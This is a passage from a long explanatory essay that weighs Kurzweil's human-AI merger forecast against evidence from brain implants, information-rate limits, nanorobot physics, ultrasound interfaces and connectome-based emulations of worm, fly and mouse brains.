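Implants already let some paralysed people talk through a computer at about half the speed of ordinary conversation. Surgeons place a few hundred electrodes on or in the brain, and software uses the signals to work out which words the person is trying to say. Kurzweil's merger would need millions of connections, signals that carry meaning into the brain as well as out of it, and a method that healthy people would accept.

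### From electrode to sentence

When a neuron fires, the voltage just outside it changes by about a ten-thousandth of a volt for about a millisecond. An electrode within roughly a tenth of a millimetre can detect this change. An implant amplifies the signal, samples it tens of thousands of times per second and counts the voltage spikes in each short interval. Electrodes on the brain's surface usually can't distinguish single cells and instead record the combined voltage of thousands.

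A decoder then turns these measurements into commands. The simplest kind, for moving a cursor, is

v = Wr + b

where r is the list of firing rates, W a table of weights, b a constant and v the cursor's velocity. With 1,000 electrodes and a cursor that moves in two dimensions, W has 2,000 entries. To find them, researchers ask the participant to imagine following a target across the screen, and choose the weights that best reproduce its known movement. They have to repeat this from time to time, because electrodes shift and the tissue around them changes.

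Speech decoders work in two stages. The participant tries to say sentences shown on a screen, and a neural network learns to estimate, many times per second, which of the roughly 40 sounds of English the person is attempting. A language model then picks the most likely sequence of words, which corrects many errors but also biases the output towards what people usually say.

### Why writing is harder than reading

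A decoder only has to find a correlation between neural activity and movement, so nobody needs to know what each neuron contributes. Because many neurons carry overlapping information about the same movement, a sample of a few hundred gives a good idea of what the whole region is doing, much as a poll does for an electorate.

Writing information into a brain requires making the right cells fire in a pattern that that particular brain will interpret correctly. Electric current is imprecise because it excites many kinds of cell near the electrode, as well as fibres passing through the area. Researchers also have no recording of the correct pattern to match, so they have to stimulate, ask the participant what it felt like, and try again.

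Brain implants can produce simple sensations. In 2021 a team in Spain reported that a blind woman with 96 electrodes in her visual cortex saw points of light and could recognise some letters. That year researchers in Pittsburgh sent touch signals from a robotic arm into the brain of the paralysed man controlling it, which cut his median time on a set of grasping tasks from 20.9 seconds to 10.2. Both experiments relied on maps in the brain, where neighbouring points correspond to neighbouring parts of the visual field or the skin, but neuroscientists know of no comparable map for a legal argument or a chess opening.

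Skills may be even harder to transfer. Jiang (2026), in *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?*, argues that copying a pianist's brain activity into someone else would work only if it also matched the recipient's hands, muscle control and habits of correcting errors. Kurzweil could reply that the skill can stay in the computer. That doesn't help much with playing the piano, since the computer would still have to control the hands, but it might help with answering a question if the brain could make sense of the answer.

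### What implants have done for patients

The best results for speech come from three studies, each with a single participant. Two of the three participants had amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS), a disease that destroys the nerve cells controlling the muscles.

| Team and year | Participant | Electrodes | Words per minute | Words wrong | Vocabulary |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stanford, 2023 | woman with ALS | 128 | 62 | 24% | 125,000 |
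| San Francisco, 2023 | woman with paralysis after a stroke | 253 | 78 | 25% | 1,024 |
| Davis, 2024 | man with ALS | 256 | 32 | 2.5% | 125,000 |

Comparing speeds alone understates the benefit of fewer errors. If errors were independent, a system that gets 24% of words wrong would get a ten-word sentence entirely right 6% of the time, while one that gets 2.5% wrong would do so 78% of the time. The Davis participant could use his system to hold real conversations. By 2025 he had used it at home for more than 4,800 hours, averaging about 56 words per minute.

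Such systems became more natural in 2025. The Davis team produced a synthetic voice within a fraction of a second of each attempted sound, and listeners understood almost 60% of the words, compared with 4% of the participant's unaided speech. A Stanford-led group decoded sentences that four participants only imagined saying, with up to 74% of words correct. In 2026 researchers funded by the US National Institutes of Health enabled people with paralysis to control an avatar that spoke and gestured at the same time, according to Ámbito's *Humanos e Inteligencia Artificial*.

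Neuralink has concentrated on letting people control a computer. Its implant has 1,024 electrodes on 64 flexible threads. The first participant, Noland Arbaugh, who is paralysed from the shoulders down, received it in January 2024 and could move a mouse pointer by imagining the movement. Most of the threads then slipped out of his brain tissue, and the company had to rewrite its software to recover his performance. It reported that he reached 8 bits per second in a pointing test, while its own engineers scored about 10 with an ordinary mouse. Neuralink said in January 2026 that it had enrolled 21 people. UNIAN's *Творець ChatGPT зайнявся розробкою технології об'єднання мозку людини з ШІ* reports that the company also began a speech trial in October 2025. Most of Neuralink's performance figures come from the company, not from independent studies.

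Synchron avoids opening the skull by threading a stent with 16 electrodes through a blood vessel to the brain's surface. Its first two participants, who pointed with an eye tracker and clicked with the implant, typed about 14 and 20 correct characters per minute. In a later American trial with six people, the device caused no deaths or lasting disability in the first year. Using fewer electrodes, placed further from the neurons, makes the operation safer but the interface much slower.

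Paradromics, a Texas company, is developing a brain implant with 421 electrodes that penetrate the cortex. Surgeons first tested it in a person in 2025, recording brain activity for several minutes during an epilepsy operation before removing the device. Later that year, American regulators approved a trial of the implant for restoring speech.

Chinese teams have tried both approaches. In March 2025 surgeons in Shanghai implanted a small device in a man who had lost all four limbs, and within weeks he was playing chess and racing games on a computer. A Tsinghua University device with only eight electrodes, resting on the membrane over the brain, let a paralysed man grasp objects with a powered glove. Another team decoded Mandarin from 256 temporary surface electrodes in a woman with epilepsy, at about 50 characters per minute and with 71% of syllables correct. She could still speak normally,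 which was several times faster than using the interface.

### What has worked in healthy people

Nobody has shown that an implant makes a healthy person think or communicate faster. Ethics boards rarely allow brain surgery on people who have no medical need for it. In 2014, an American neurologist avoided this restriction by having electrodes implanted in his own healthy brain in Belize. He temporarily lost the ability to speak, and surgeons later removed most of the hardware. Neuralink plans to start putting implants in healthy people by 2030, according to UNIAN.

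Methods that work from outside the skull have been tested on healthy volunteers, with weaker results. Scientific American's *A Brain Scanner Combined with an AI Language Model* describes a 2023 decoder that could recover the gist of stories people heard or imagined. Each volunteer first spent about 16 hours in the scanner, which measures blood flow, a signal that lags neural activity by several seconds. In 2025, researchers at Meta tried to reconstruct what 35 healthy volunteers were typing. On average, they got 32% of characters wrong with a room-sized magnetic scanner and 67% wrong with electrodes on the scalp.

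Sending information into the brain from outside the skull is slower still. In 2014, *Conscious Brain-to-Brain Communication in Humans Using Non-Invasive Technologies* reported an experiment in which a volunteer in India sent the word "hola" to one in France. The researchers coded the word in 20 bits and repeated it seven times to guard against errors, making 140 bits. For each bit, magnetic pulses either made the receiver see a flash of light or did not. At about two bits per minute, sending the word took over an hour.

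### A forecast that has come due

Nordmann (2008), in *Singular Simplicity*, gave brain interfaces as an example of careless extrapolation. People could use them to send a computer 2 bits per minute in 2002 and 40 bits per minute, or five letters, in 2006. The extrapolation he criticized was that brain links would be as fast as speech by 2020 if progress continued at this rate.

A twentyfold gain in four years is one doubling every 11 months. At 8 bits per letter, speech at 150 five-letter words per minute comes to 6,000 bits per minute, which that pace would have reached by about 2013. By 2020 it would have reached

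40 × 20^(14/4) ≈ 1.4 million bits per minute

or well over 200 times the speed of speech. The forecast of 2020 therefore assumed slower growth, a doubling roughly every two years, which is close to Moore's law.

In 2020 the fastest implant decoded imagined handwriting at about 90 characters, or 18 words, per minute, about an eighth of the speed of speech. In 2023 the San Francisco system reached 78 words per minute. From 2006 to 2023 the record doubled about every 2.7 years. The forecast was wrong about the date, but less wrong than Nordmann's scorn suggests.

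Nordmann objected that sending the bits took great concentration and was far more tedious than speaking. That was true of the systems he knew, but someone who now uses a speech implant for thousands of hours at home presumably finds it tolerable. His other objection, that a true link to the mind would require knowing much more about how specific thoughts correspond to events in the brain, has held up better. Engineers made most of their progress without that knowledge, by decoding the commands the brain sends to the mouth and hands. This approach also limits how high the curve can go, because a system that decodes attempted speech can't run faster than the person can attempt to speak.

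### How many channels a merger needs

A channel here means one electrode or other point of contact. Kurzweil expects an interface with a few million to a few tens of millions of channels, according to *Halfway to the Singularity*, which cites his 2024 book. His older account of nanorobots called for billions.

In 2011 the neuroscientists Ian Stevenson and Konrad Kording surveyed five decades of experiments, mostly on animals, and found that the number of neurons researchers could record at once had doubled about every 7.4 years. At that pace, going from 1,000 channels to ten million takes log₂(10,000) = 13.3 doublings, or 98 years. The last column gives the pace needed to reach ten million channels by 2045, starting from 1,000 in 2026.

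| Channels | Doublings from 1,000 | Years at 7.4 per doubling | Doubling time needed for 2045 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 million | 11.6 | 85 | 1.6 years |
| 10 million | 13.3 | 98 | 1.4 years |
| 30 million | 14.9 | 110 | 1.3 years |
| 1 billion | 19.9 | 147 | 11 months |

More recent progress in people has been faster than the survey's trend. The first participant in the BrainGate trials had 96 electrodes in 2004, and Neuralink's first participant had 1,024 in 2024, so the number doubled every 5.9 years on average. That same year, surgeons working with the company Precision Neuroscience briefly laid 4,096 electrodes on the surface of a patient's brain. If that counts as the record, the doubling time falls to 3.7 years and the trend would reach ten million channels in the mid-2060s. This comparison is generous, however, because surface electrodes don't isolate single neurons.

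Neuralink announced in 2025 that it aimed for more than 25,000 channels per implant by 2028. If it succeeds, doubling that number every two years would bring it to about ten million channels per implant by 2045.

A change of method can also suddenly increase the number of neurons recorded. In 2021, researchers at Rockefeller University used a microscope to record about a million neurons in a mouse's cortex at once. But they had genetically altered the neurons to glow when active, replaced part of the skull with a window and held the mouse's head still. They could also record each neuron only about twice per second.

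Heat limits how many electrodes an implant can have. The amplifiers in a prototype that Neuralink described in 2019 used about 5 microwatts per channel. Ten million such amplifiers would use 50 watts, more than twice what the brain itself uses, and would overheat the tissue around them. To implant that many, engineers would have to make each channel far more efficient as well as smaller.

### Ten bits per second

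More channels may not make a person much faster. Zheng and Meister (2024), in *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*, estimate that human behaviour carries only about 10 bits of information per second, whatever the activity. They base this on the number of outcomes a person could have chosen between in a given time, ignoring variations that don't affect the task.

An expert typist types 120 words per minute, or about 10 characters per second. Because English is so predictable, each character carries only about 1 bit of information, which puts the typist's rate at about 10 bits per second. This rate doesn't count how hard the typist presses the keys, because that doesn't change the text.

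Slow fingers don't seem to explain the figure. In blindfold Rubik's cube contests, players study the cube before solving it without looking. One record holder took about 5.5 seconds to take in one of roughly 2⁶⁵ possible arrangements. That is 65 bits in 5.5 seconds, or about 11.8 bits per second, for perception alone. A champion who memorised a shuffled pack of cards in 12.74 seconds took in about 18 bits per second.

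Their own table includes higher figures, such as 28 to 45 bits per second for reading and 30 to 50 for recognising objects in half a second. The answer also depends on what one counts, and *What Needs to be Known* (2025) cites estimates for speech of about 39 bits per second measured by its sounds and about 13 measured by its words. *The restless brain* cites an older estimate of 100 bits per second or less for the bandwidth of conscious awareness. "Ten" is therefore best read as between 5 and 50, and perhaps as high as 100.

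A more serious objection is that the method leaves out most of what the brain does. The neuroscientist Britton Sauerbrei pointed out that standing, walking and recovering from a stumble require a constant flow of unconscious signals, and that including them would give a vastly higher rate. Zheng and Meister accept that the brain handles far more information than it uses for deliberate choices, and put the capacity of the light-sensitive cells in one eye at 1.6 billion bits per second. They claim that little of this information reaches behaviour. The higher rate matters more for someone who wants a robotic leg, and Zheng and Meister's lower rate for someone who wants to tell a computer what to do.

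*Thinking Slowly*, an account from the researchers' own university, Caltech, concludes that people would communicate through a neural interface at the same 10 bits per second. By the conversion used for the typist, the San Francisco implant's 78 words per minute come to 6.5 bits per second before errors, and speech at 160 words per minute comes to 13. Implants have therefore already closed much of the gap with speech for people who can't speak, but they have little to offer people who can. Even at 50 bits per second, a healthy user would communicate about four times as fast as by talking. Matt Angle, the head of Paradromics, has a commercial reason to dispute the limit, but he too puts human perception and behaviour at less than 50 bits per second.

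His company has reported reading more than 200 bits per second from the brains of sheep listening to tones. This is consistent with the limit because the sheep weren't trying to express anything. Jiang distinguishes what a device can decode from what a person has chosen to communicate. A word may become active in the brain while the person is still deciding whether to say it, and an interface that sent every such word would be faster but would send words its user hadn't chosen to say. Jiang also allows that the brain might form plans faster than anyone can now act on them, since all the existing measurements come from people using their bodies.

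The estimate is strong evidence against Musk's hope that a wider output channel would let people keep up with AI. It is weaker evidence against the closer link that Kurzweil envisions, because much more information moves within the brain. By Zheng and Meister's figures, a single cortical neuron carries about 10 bits per second, so ten million channels could carry 100 million bits per second, about as much as an optic nerve. But people already have two optic nerves and still make choices at 10 bits per second. Unless the artificial part also made the choices, a merged person might see more options without choosing among them any faster.

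### Nanorobots and their physics

Kurzweil's nanorobots, which he has described as made from DNA strands, would reach neurons without surgery by travelling through the capillaries, which pass within about 20 micrometres of nearly every neuron. Each robot would have to stay in place, detect and trigger signals through the vessel wall, get power and communicate with the outside of the body, all within a vessel less than 10 micrometres wide.

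The physicist Richard Jones questioned this in *Rupturing the Nanotech Rapture*, published in the same 2008 issue of IEEE Spectrum as Nordmann's essay. He mainly criticized Drexler's idea of shrinking ordinary engineering, with its rigid gears and bearings, to the scale of molecules, arguing that physical conditions are very different at that scale.

In a liquid, molecules constantly knock small objects about, which is known as Brownian motion. A sphere of radius r drifts in time t by a typical distance of

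√(2Dt), where D = kT/(6πηr)

Here k is Boltzmann's constant, T the temperature and η the liquid's viscosity. In blood plasma, a robot one micrometre wide drifts nearly its own width in a second, while the blood carries it hundreds of times further. A loose part ten nanometres wide drifts nearly its own width in a millionth of a second. Brownian motion is therefore a much bigger problem for the robot's machinery than for its steering.

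Drexler answered that the parts would be stiff and held in place. Heat displaces a part on a spring of stiffness K by about √(kT/K). A part with a stiffness of 10 newtons per metre moves about 0.02 nanometres, much less than the width of an atom. A soft part, at 0.01 newtons per metre, moves about 0.65 nanometres, the width of several atoms. This would work if engineers could build rigid, diamond-like parts with atomic precision, but nobody has yet built a working machine of this kind.

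Stickiness is harder to avoid. As objects shrink, they have more surface for their volume, so the weak attraction between surfaces becomes enough to jam moving parts. In blood, proteins also coat any foreign surface within minutes. Defenders propose sealing the machinery in a casing with a vacuum inside. Jones replied that a robot still has to take in fuel or materials from its surroundings, and that every opening could let in water and stray molecules.

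Building a power supply into each robot would be harder than providing enough power for all of them. Ten million robots using a billionth of a watt each would together produce only a hundredth of a watt of heat. But each would need its own fuel cell or receiver, and an antenna a micrometre long is very poor at picking up radio waves. Immune cells in the liver and spleen are another difficulty, because they remove most foreign particles from the blood, often within hours.

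The usual reply to these objections is that cells are already full of molecular machines, and that white blood cells travel through capillaries, find targets and act on them. Jones agreed that biology proves sophisticated nanomachines are possible, but he thought it didn't support the rigid kind he was criticizing. Proteins are soft, assemble themselves, and use Brownian motion and stickiness rather than being hindered by them. His objections are therefore strong against miniature diamond gears but much weaker against the DNA machines Kurzweil now describes. DNA devices are slow, however. They usually take seconds or minutes to change shape, while neurons signal in milliseconds.

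Existing medical nanotechnology mostly delivers drugs or genetic material, and none of the particles in the following examples sends data to a computer. The fatty particles in some Covid-19 vaccines deliver genetic instructions to cells. In 2018 researchers delivered a clotting agent to tumours in mice using folded sheets of DNA that open when they meet a protein found in tumour blood vessels. UVA Research News' *Focused Ultrasound to Transform Brain Disease Treatment* (2026) describes work on using focused ultrasound to get gene-carrying nanoparticles past the blood-brain barrier, the lining that keeps most substances in the blood out of the brain.

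Two recent devices come closer to robots. In 2025 researchers at the universities of Pennsylvania and Michigan described a programmable swimming robot with its own processor, powered by light. It measured 200 by 300 by 50 micrometres, at least 20 times too wide for a capillary. That year a team at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology attached cell-sized electronic devices to living immune cells and injected them into mice. The cells carried the devices through the blood to an inflamed region of the brain, where the researchers used infrared light from outside to make the devices stimulate nearby neurons. This is good evidence that disguising a device as part of the body can overcome the immune problem. The devices could not record signals, compute or tell one neuron from another, and inflammation determined where they went.

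### Molecules and ultrasound

Merge Labs, which Altman co-founded, started in January 2026 with 252 million dollars. It proposes an approach partway between implants and nanorobots. In a statement quoted in Observer's *Sam Altman’s Latest Startup Takes On Elon Musk’s Neuralink* (2026), the company says it will connect with neurons "using molecules instead of electrodes", send and receive information by methods such as ultrasound, and avoid implants in brain tissue.

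It has not published a full design, but its founders' field suggests how this could work. *Sonogenetics Offers Promise to Startup Neurotech Firms* (Rice, 2025) describes a technique in which researchers deliver genes that make chosen cells respond to ultrasound. This could solve one of the main problems of writing to the brain with electrodes, because researchers can use the genes to target a type of cell and the ultrasound beam to target a place. Other genes could make active neurons visible to ultrasound. The patient would avoid open brain surgery but would have to accept a lasting genetic change to the brain, which has its own safety and regulatory hurdles.

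The skull limits the detail of ultrasound images because it absorbs high-frequency sound. At one million cycles per second, a frequency that passes through fairly well, the wavelength in tissue is about 1.5 millimetres. A cubic millimetre of human cortex contains tens of thousands of neurons. Aleph, a company working on a similar device, published a detailed image of the blood vessels in a living person's brain, taken through the skull, in *Ultrasound imaging of the brain* (2026). The company says the physics allows a million separate points, each under a millimetre across. That would come close to the number of channels Kurzweil wants, but each point would average the activity of about 100,000 neurons, and the blood flow it measures takes seconds to respond. Such an interface might show what kind of thing a person is thinking about without detecting the thought as it forms.

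Merge and its backers hope AI will compensate for poor signals. In *Investing in Merge Labs* (2026), OpenAI expects software that can interpret a user's intent from "limited and noisy signals". Speech implants already rely on language models this way. The method works less well for unusual thoughts, which a model is least able to predict.

Time is a more immediate obstacle than money. Constantin (2026) reports in *‘The pieces are finally in place’* that Bridge Neurotech raised another 13.5 million dollars in October 2026 to read the brain with ultrasound. But Merge itself thinks about its goal "in decades rather than years", and it launched only 19 years before 2045. A method that depends on gene delivery would have to go through animal studies and patient trials in that time before healthy people could use it.

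## Whether a brain can be copied into a computer

Nobody has copied an animal's brain into a computer, not even that of a worm with 302 neurons. Researchers have complete wiring diagrams of the worm and the fruit fly, and models built from them correctly predict some behaviour. The largest pieces of mouse and human brain mapped in similar detail are about a cubic millimetre. Even a perfect map would leave out much of what makes a brain work.

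Uploading would avoid both the interface with living tissue and the slowness of neurons. But engineers would need far more complete measurements of the brain than any implant requires.

### Scanning, modelling and running

To scan a brain today, researchers preserve it with chemicals, cut it into slices tens of nanometres thick and photograph each slice with an electron microscope. Software traces every neuron from slice to slice, and people correct its mistakes. The method destroys the brain, so it can't provide the backup of a living person that Kurzweil hopes for. It also shows the shapes of cells but very few of the molecules in them.

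Researchers then turn the scan into a model by giving each neuron and synapse an equation. The scan shows which cells connect, but not most of the numbers in those equations.

Running the model means computing all its equations step by step, ideally with a simulated body that supplies sensations and carries out movements. Simulating a large brain requires more memory and faster links between chips than most computers have. Researchers also lack an agreed test of whether a copy works, for a brain of any size.

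*State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons et al., 2025) distinguishes an emulation from a simulation. A simulation only has to produce the right outputs, while an emulation produces them through the same internal causes as the original. The report's example is a language model trained on somebody's diary. The model may imitate the writer well, but if asked about a childhood event that the diary leaves out, it will probably invent an answer. An emulation of the writer's brain would retrieve the memory or report that there was none.

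### The worm

In 1986 a British team published a map of the nervous system of the roundworm *C. elegans*, which is about a millimetre long. The map includes about 5,000 chemical synapses and 600 gap junctions, where current passes directly between cells. The work took 15 years. The team's computer had too little memory for the task, at 64 kilobytes, so they traced the neurons with coloured pens on printed photographs.

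An ordinary home computer can run a model of the worm's 302 neurons. If computing power and a wiring diagram were enough, someone would have emulated the worm long ago. OpenWorm, a community project that began in 2011, has produced a simulated worm that crawls. But its signals pass only from the neurons to the body, so it can't react to its surroundings.

BAAIWorm, published in 2024, added the missing feedback. It models 136 neurons in detail along with 96 muscles, and the simulated worm zigzags towards an attractive chemical much as a real one does. Its developers adjusted the connections until the network's activity resembled recordings from living worms, so the resemblance is only weak evidence that the model is right. The model also covers only one behaviour, whereas real worms sleep, search for food and learn to avoid smells they associate with harm.

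Signals between the worm's neurons often take routes that its wiring map doesn't predict, partly because neurons release chemicals that reach cells they have no synapse with. Researchers found this in 2023 by using light to activate neurons in the worm's head one at a time and measuring how the others responded, covering 23,433 pairs.

Zanichelli and colleagues blame the slow progress largely on immature instruments and uncoordinated research. Nobody could activate worm neurons with light until 2005, and nobody has yet recorded 90% of the worm's neurons at once. They estimate that fewer than 500 people worldwide work directly on brain emulation. The lack of a faithful worm emulation after four decades is therefore weaker evidence against uploading than it seems. But it shows that cheaper computing doesn't bring an emulation closer if the measurements are missing, so Kurzweil's price curve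 can't be used to predict when one will arrive.

### The fruit fly

In 2024 the FlyWire consortium published a map of an adult female fruit fly's brain, with about 140,000 neurons and 50 million synapses. Philip Shiu and colleagues turned it into a working model the same year. Each model neuron adds up its inputs, gradually loses the charge it has built up, and fires if the charge reaches a threshold. The strength of the connection from one neuron to another is

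w = W × n × s

where n is the number of synapses between them, s is +1 if the first neuron excites the second and −1 if it inhibits it, and W is a single number for the whole brain. The map supplied n, and software guessed s from the appearance of the synapses. The researchers set W so that a strong taste of sugar made the neuron that extends the fly's mouthparts fire at about 80% of its maximum rate.

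The model then predicted which neurons would respond to tastes or to movements of the antennae, and what would happen if researchers silenced or activated particular cells. Experiments on real flies agreed with 91% of its 164 predictions about feeding and grooming. The model also revealed that one group of taste neurons inhibits feeding.

That is impressive for a model with one adjustable number, and it is the best evidence so far that wiring determines much of what a brain does. But the percentage doesn't show how hard the predictions were. If most neurons have no effect on feeding, a model that always predicted "no effect" would score well too. Feeding and grooming are also simple reactions, in which a signal from a sense organ leads fairly directly to a movement. The model has no spontaneous activity, no gap junctions and no learning, so it can't predict how a hungry fly differs from a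 full one.

A larger map followed in September 2026. It covers the brain and nerve cord of a male fly, with over 166,000 neurons and 125 million connections (Januszewski and Jain, 2026, *A connectomics milestone*). Because it includes the cord, researchers can follow signals from the eyes to the legs.

### The "uploaded" flies of 2026

In March 2026 the San Francisco company Eon Systems released a video of a virtual fly that walks to food, stops to clean itself and eats. Its chief executive then seemed to confirm on X that the company had uploaded a fruit fly, according to Carboncopies, an organisation that promotes brain emulation.

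Eon Systems' technical account, *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026), claims much less. Eon combined Shiu's brain model with an existing physics simulation of a fly's body, and the two exchange signals every 15 milliseconds. When the virtual fly touches sugar or gathers dust, the program activates the matching sensory neurons. It then reads the activity of a handful of the more than 1,000 neurons that carry commands out of the brain, and uses it to set the fly's speed and direction or to start grooming or feeding. Eon's staff chose by hand how strongly each of these neurons affects the body. Separate controllers, trained to imitate real flies, move the legs.

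Eon describes the fly's vision as "decorative" because it hardly affects behaviour. The fly also largely lacks learning, hormones and internal states such as hunger. The company warns against treating the fly as proof that structure alone is enough to recover an animal's behaviour.

The trained controllers produce the lifelike walk, so it is no evidence that the brain model is accurate. The Transmitter's *‘Digital sphinx’ raises questions about connectome models* describes another experiment showing how little such realism proves. Two weeks after Eon's announcement, researchers connected a model of the worm's nervous system to a virtual fly's body and trained a neural network to translate the activity of the worm's motor neurons into leg movements. The result walked like a fly, although worms have no legs. The researchers concluded that a randomly wired network would have done just as well.

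Eon showed that a model based on a real wiring diagram can control a body and respond to what the body encounters. The links from sugar to feeding and from dust to grooming come from the wiring diagram, though Shiu's model had already reproduced both without a body. According to Mindplex's *So has a fruit fly been uploaded?*, Kenneth Hayworth, an Eon adviser who says he takes uploading seriously, wrote that he had advised the company not to claim it had uploaded a fly unless it had very good evidence.

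The male fly map prompted more such videos, in which fly brains seemed to play computer games. Mineault (2026), in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?*, examined those whose code he could find. Most didn't demonstrate a full loop from sensation to movement. The Beat Saber fly had trained on one song, couldn't play others and made little use of what it saw.

### A cubic millimetre of cortex

In 2025 the MICrONS consortium published a map of a cubic millimetre of a mouse's visual cortex, about 0.2% of its brain. Before cutting up the tissue, the researchers had recorded the activity of about 75,000 of its neurons while the mouse watched videos. Members of the consortium also trained a neural network on such recordings, and it could predict how the neurons would respond to new kinds of video. The network is a simulation by the definition above, because it learned from the neurons' activity and not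 from their wiring.

Surgeons removed the human sample, about the same size, from a patient's temporal cortex to reach the source of epileptic seizures. *A petavoxel fragment of human cerebral cortex reconstructed at nanoscale resolution* (Shapson-Coe, Berger and colleagues, 2024) reports about 57,000 cells in it, including some 16,000 neurons. Scientific American's *A Cubic Millimeter of a Human Brain Has Been Mapped* describes new anatomy that the map revealed, such as cells that wrap around themselves in knots. But without recordings of the same neurons' activity, nobody can test whether a model of this tissue behaves as the tissue did.

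| Tissue | Neurons | Synapses | Image data (terabytes) | Neurons people have checked | What a model predicted correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole worm | 302 | 5,000 | 4–12 | all | crawling towards a chemical |
| Fly brain | 140,000 | 50 million | 80 | all | 91% of 164 tests on feeding and grooming |
| Mouse cortex, 1 mm³ | 120,000 | 523 million | 1,600 | a small fraction | responses to new videos |
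| Human cortex, 1 mm³ | 16,000 | 150 million | 1,400 | 104 | nothing tested |

The data volumes for the worm and fly are estimates for a resolution of 10 nanometres. The mouse sample has fewer neurons than the fly's brain but ten times as many synapses, which is one reason mammalian tissue is much harder to map.

Eon plans to emulate a whole mouse brain, with its 70 million neurons, within two years, according to The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly*. The obstacle is mapping the brain, as current projects aim to map only 10 cubic millimetres, or 2 to 3% of it. Computing power would not prevent the emulation. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that a simple model of the mouse brain needs one to two terabytes of memory, which four to eight of today's largest AI chips provide.

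Eon could fill the gap with statistically plausible wiring. Researchers in the United States and Japan did this in November 2025, when they ran a model of the whole mouse cortex, with about nine million neurons and 26 billion synapses, on the Japanese supercomputer Fugaku. They showed that a computer can handle a detailed model of that size, but a model with invented connections isn't a copy of any particular mouse's brain.

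### From a cubic millimetre to a whole brain

A human brain has a volume of roughly 1.2 million cubic millimetres. At the data density of the human sample, a scan of the whole brain would produce

1.4 petabytes × 1,200,000 ≈ 1.7 million petabytes, or 1.7 zettabytes

The 2025 report gives 2 to 2.8 zettabytes for a resolution of 10 nanometres in every direction. At 15 dollars per terabyte, hard disks for 1.7 zettabytes would cost about 25 billion dollars. AI-based compression has shrunk such images by a factor of up to 128, and at that ratio the disks would cost about 200 million dollars. Storage is therefore expensive but not the main obstacle.

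Checking the map would take far more work. People spent the equivalent of 33 years correcting the 2024 fly map. The male fly map took 44 years of human labour, according to MRC LMB's *First complete connectome of male fly central nervous system*. If a working year has 2,000 hours, the two maps took 28 and 32 minutes per neuron. At half an hour each, the 70 million neurons of a mouse would take 17,500 working years, and the 86 billion neurons of a human would take about 21 million. The true figures would be higher without better software, because mammalian neurons are larger and more complicated than fly neurons.

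Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that the cost of mapping one neuron, including imaging and checking, fell from 16,500 dollars for the original worm map to about 100 dollars in recent work on zebrafish larvae. At 100 dollars per neuron, mapping a mouse brain would cost 7 billion dollars and a human brain 8.6 trillion. To map a human brain for a billion dollars, researchers would have to cut the cost a further 8,600-fold, to about one cent per neuron. The cost has halved about every five years since 1986, and at that pace the reduction would take nearly 70 years.

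That trend rests on only two data points, and AI could change it. Tracing a neuron through a stack of images has a checkable answer, and AI has improved fastest at tasks of that kind. The newest tracing software makes key errors at a tenth of the earlier rate or less, which should lower the cost of checking to about that of imaging, according to the 2025 report. Researchers are also developing molecular barcodes, which give each neuron its own label so that software can match fragments of the same neuron. Mapping could therefore speed up much more than implants. Even so, Januszewski and Jain, who work on these maps at Google, write that modelling all the neurons in a human brain "remains out of reach".

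### What a wiring diagram leaves out

Two synapses that look alike may differ in strength, which affects whether a signal makes the next neuron fire. A signal's effect also depends on the receptors, the molecules that detect the chemical a synapse releases. Glutamate, for example, mostly excites neurons in the human brain but often inhibits them in flies, so Shiu's model treats it as inhibitory. An electron microscope shows almost nothing of the receptors.

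Other chemicals change how whole circuits behave, so the same wiring can produce different behaviour depending on which of them are present. The worm's genes encode more than 300 neuropeptides, small protein-like signals that can act over seconds or hours, and researchers have matched them with receptors in 461 combinations. At the time of the 2025 report, no simulation of the worm included neuropeptides.

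A copy also needs the rules by which synapses change with experience. Without them, it might remember the original's past but could not form new lasting memories. A copy that can't learn could contribute little to a runaway growth of intelligence.

The electrical activity that a scan misses probably matters less. Surgeons sometimes cool patients until their brains show no electrical activity, and the patients usually wake with their memories intact. Long-term memories must therefore survive in the brain's physical structure, although that structure may include molecules that today's scans don't show.

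Individual differences make the problem harder. As many as 40 to 50% of synaptic connections can differ between two worms of the same age and sex. The worms still behave much alike, so many of these differences may not matter for ordinary behaviour. But a map of one human brain could not replace a map of another, because a person's memories presumably depend on such differences.

### Whether researchers can fill the gaps

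Supporters of emulation argue that researchers can infer the missing values from better scans. In expansion microscopy, researchers soak the tissue in a gel that swells, so that an ordinary light microscope can show synapses along with labelled proteins. No one has yet used the method to map a complete brain with molecular labels, but it could answer much of the objection about receptors.

Researchers can also tune unknown values until a model does what the brain does. Janne Lappalainen and colleagues tried this in 2024 with a model of about 45,000 neurons in the fly's visual system. They took the wiring from maps and adjusted the other values, which they assumed were the same for all cells of a type, until the network could detect motion in film clips. The model cells then responded to light, darkness and direction much as real ones do, although the researchers had not trained them on recordings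 of neural activity. The results were much worse with incorrect wiring. This is strong evidence that wiring and a known purpose can together determine much of the rest. However, the purpose of the human cortex is much harder to state than that of a motion detector.

Fitting a model to recorded activity doesn't require knowing the purpose, but recordings alone may fit many different models. Suppose neurons A and B both connect to C, and the activity of C is

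C = a × A + b × B

where a and b are the strengths of the two connections. If A and B are always equally active, the recordings reveal only the sum a + b. To separate the two strengths, researchers have to activate A without B. The fly has about 20 billion possible pairs of neurons, far too many to test this way, but only about 0.01% of them share a synapse. A wiring diagram thus reduces the task to some two million pairs, provided that signals outside the synapses can be ignored, which wasn't true in the worm.

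Models that ignore the wiring need a lot of data. Neural networks trained on recordings from 284 worms predicted activity up to about 20 seconds ahead. Extending that to about two minutes would take recordings from roughly 8,400 worms. The larval zebrafish, which has about 100,000 neurons and a transparent brain, may provide a better test of whether wiring helps. Google has released a preliminary dataset that combines brain-wide activity and wiring from the same fish, so researchers can check whether a model predicts the activity better when it is built on the wiring.

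Nobody expects to record every neuron in a living human brain, so emulating one would depend on rules, learned from small animals, for inferring what a cell does from its structure and molecules. Rules that give every cell of a type the same typical values might be enough to emulate a working human brain. But copying a particular person would require the actual strengths of that person's synapses, and because the scan destroys the brain, nobody could check them against the original afterward.

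## Whether the result would be the same conscious person

An emulation of a person's brain could talk and act exactly like that person and still feel nothing. It could also be conscious but be someone else, as an identical twin is. These are separate questions because consciousness depends on what the emulation itself is like, and identity depends on how it is related to the original person.

### Replacing neurons one at a time

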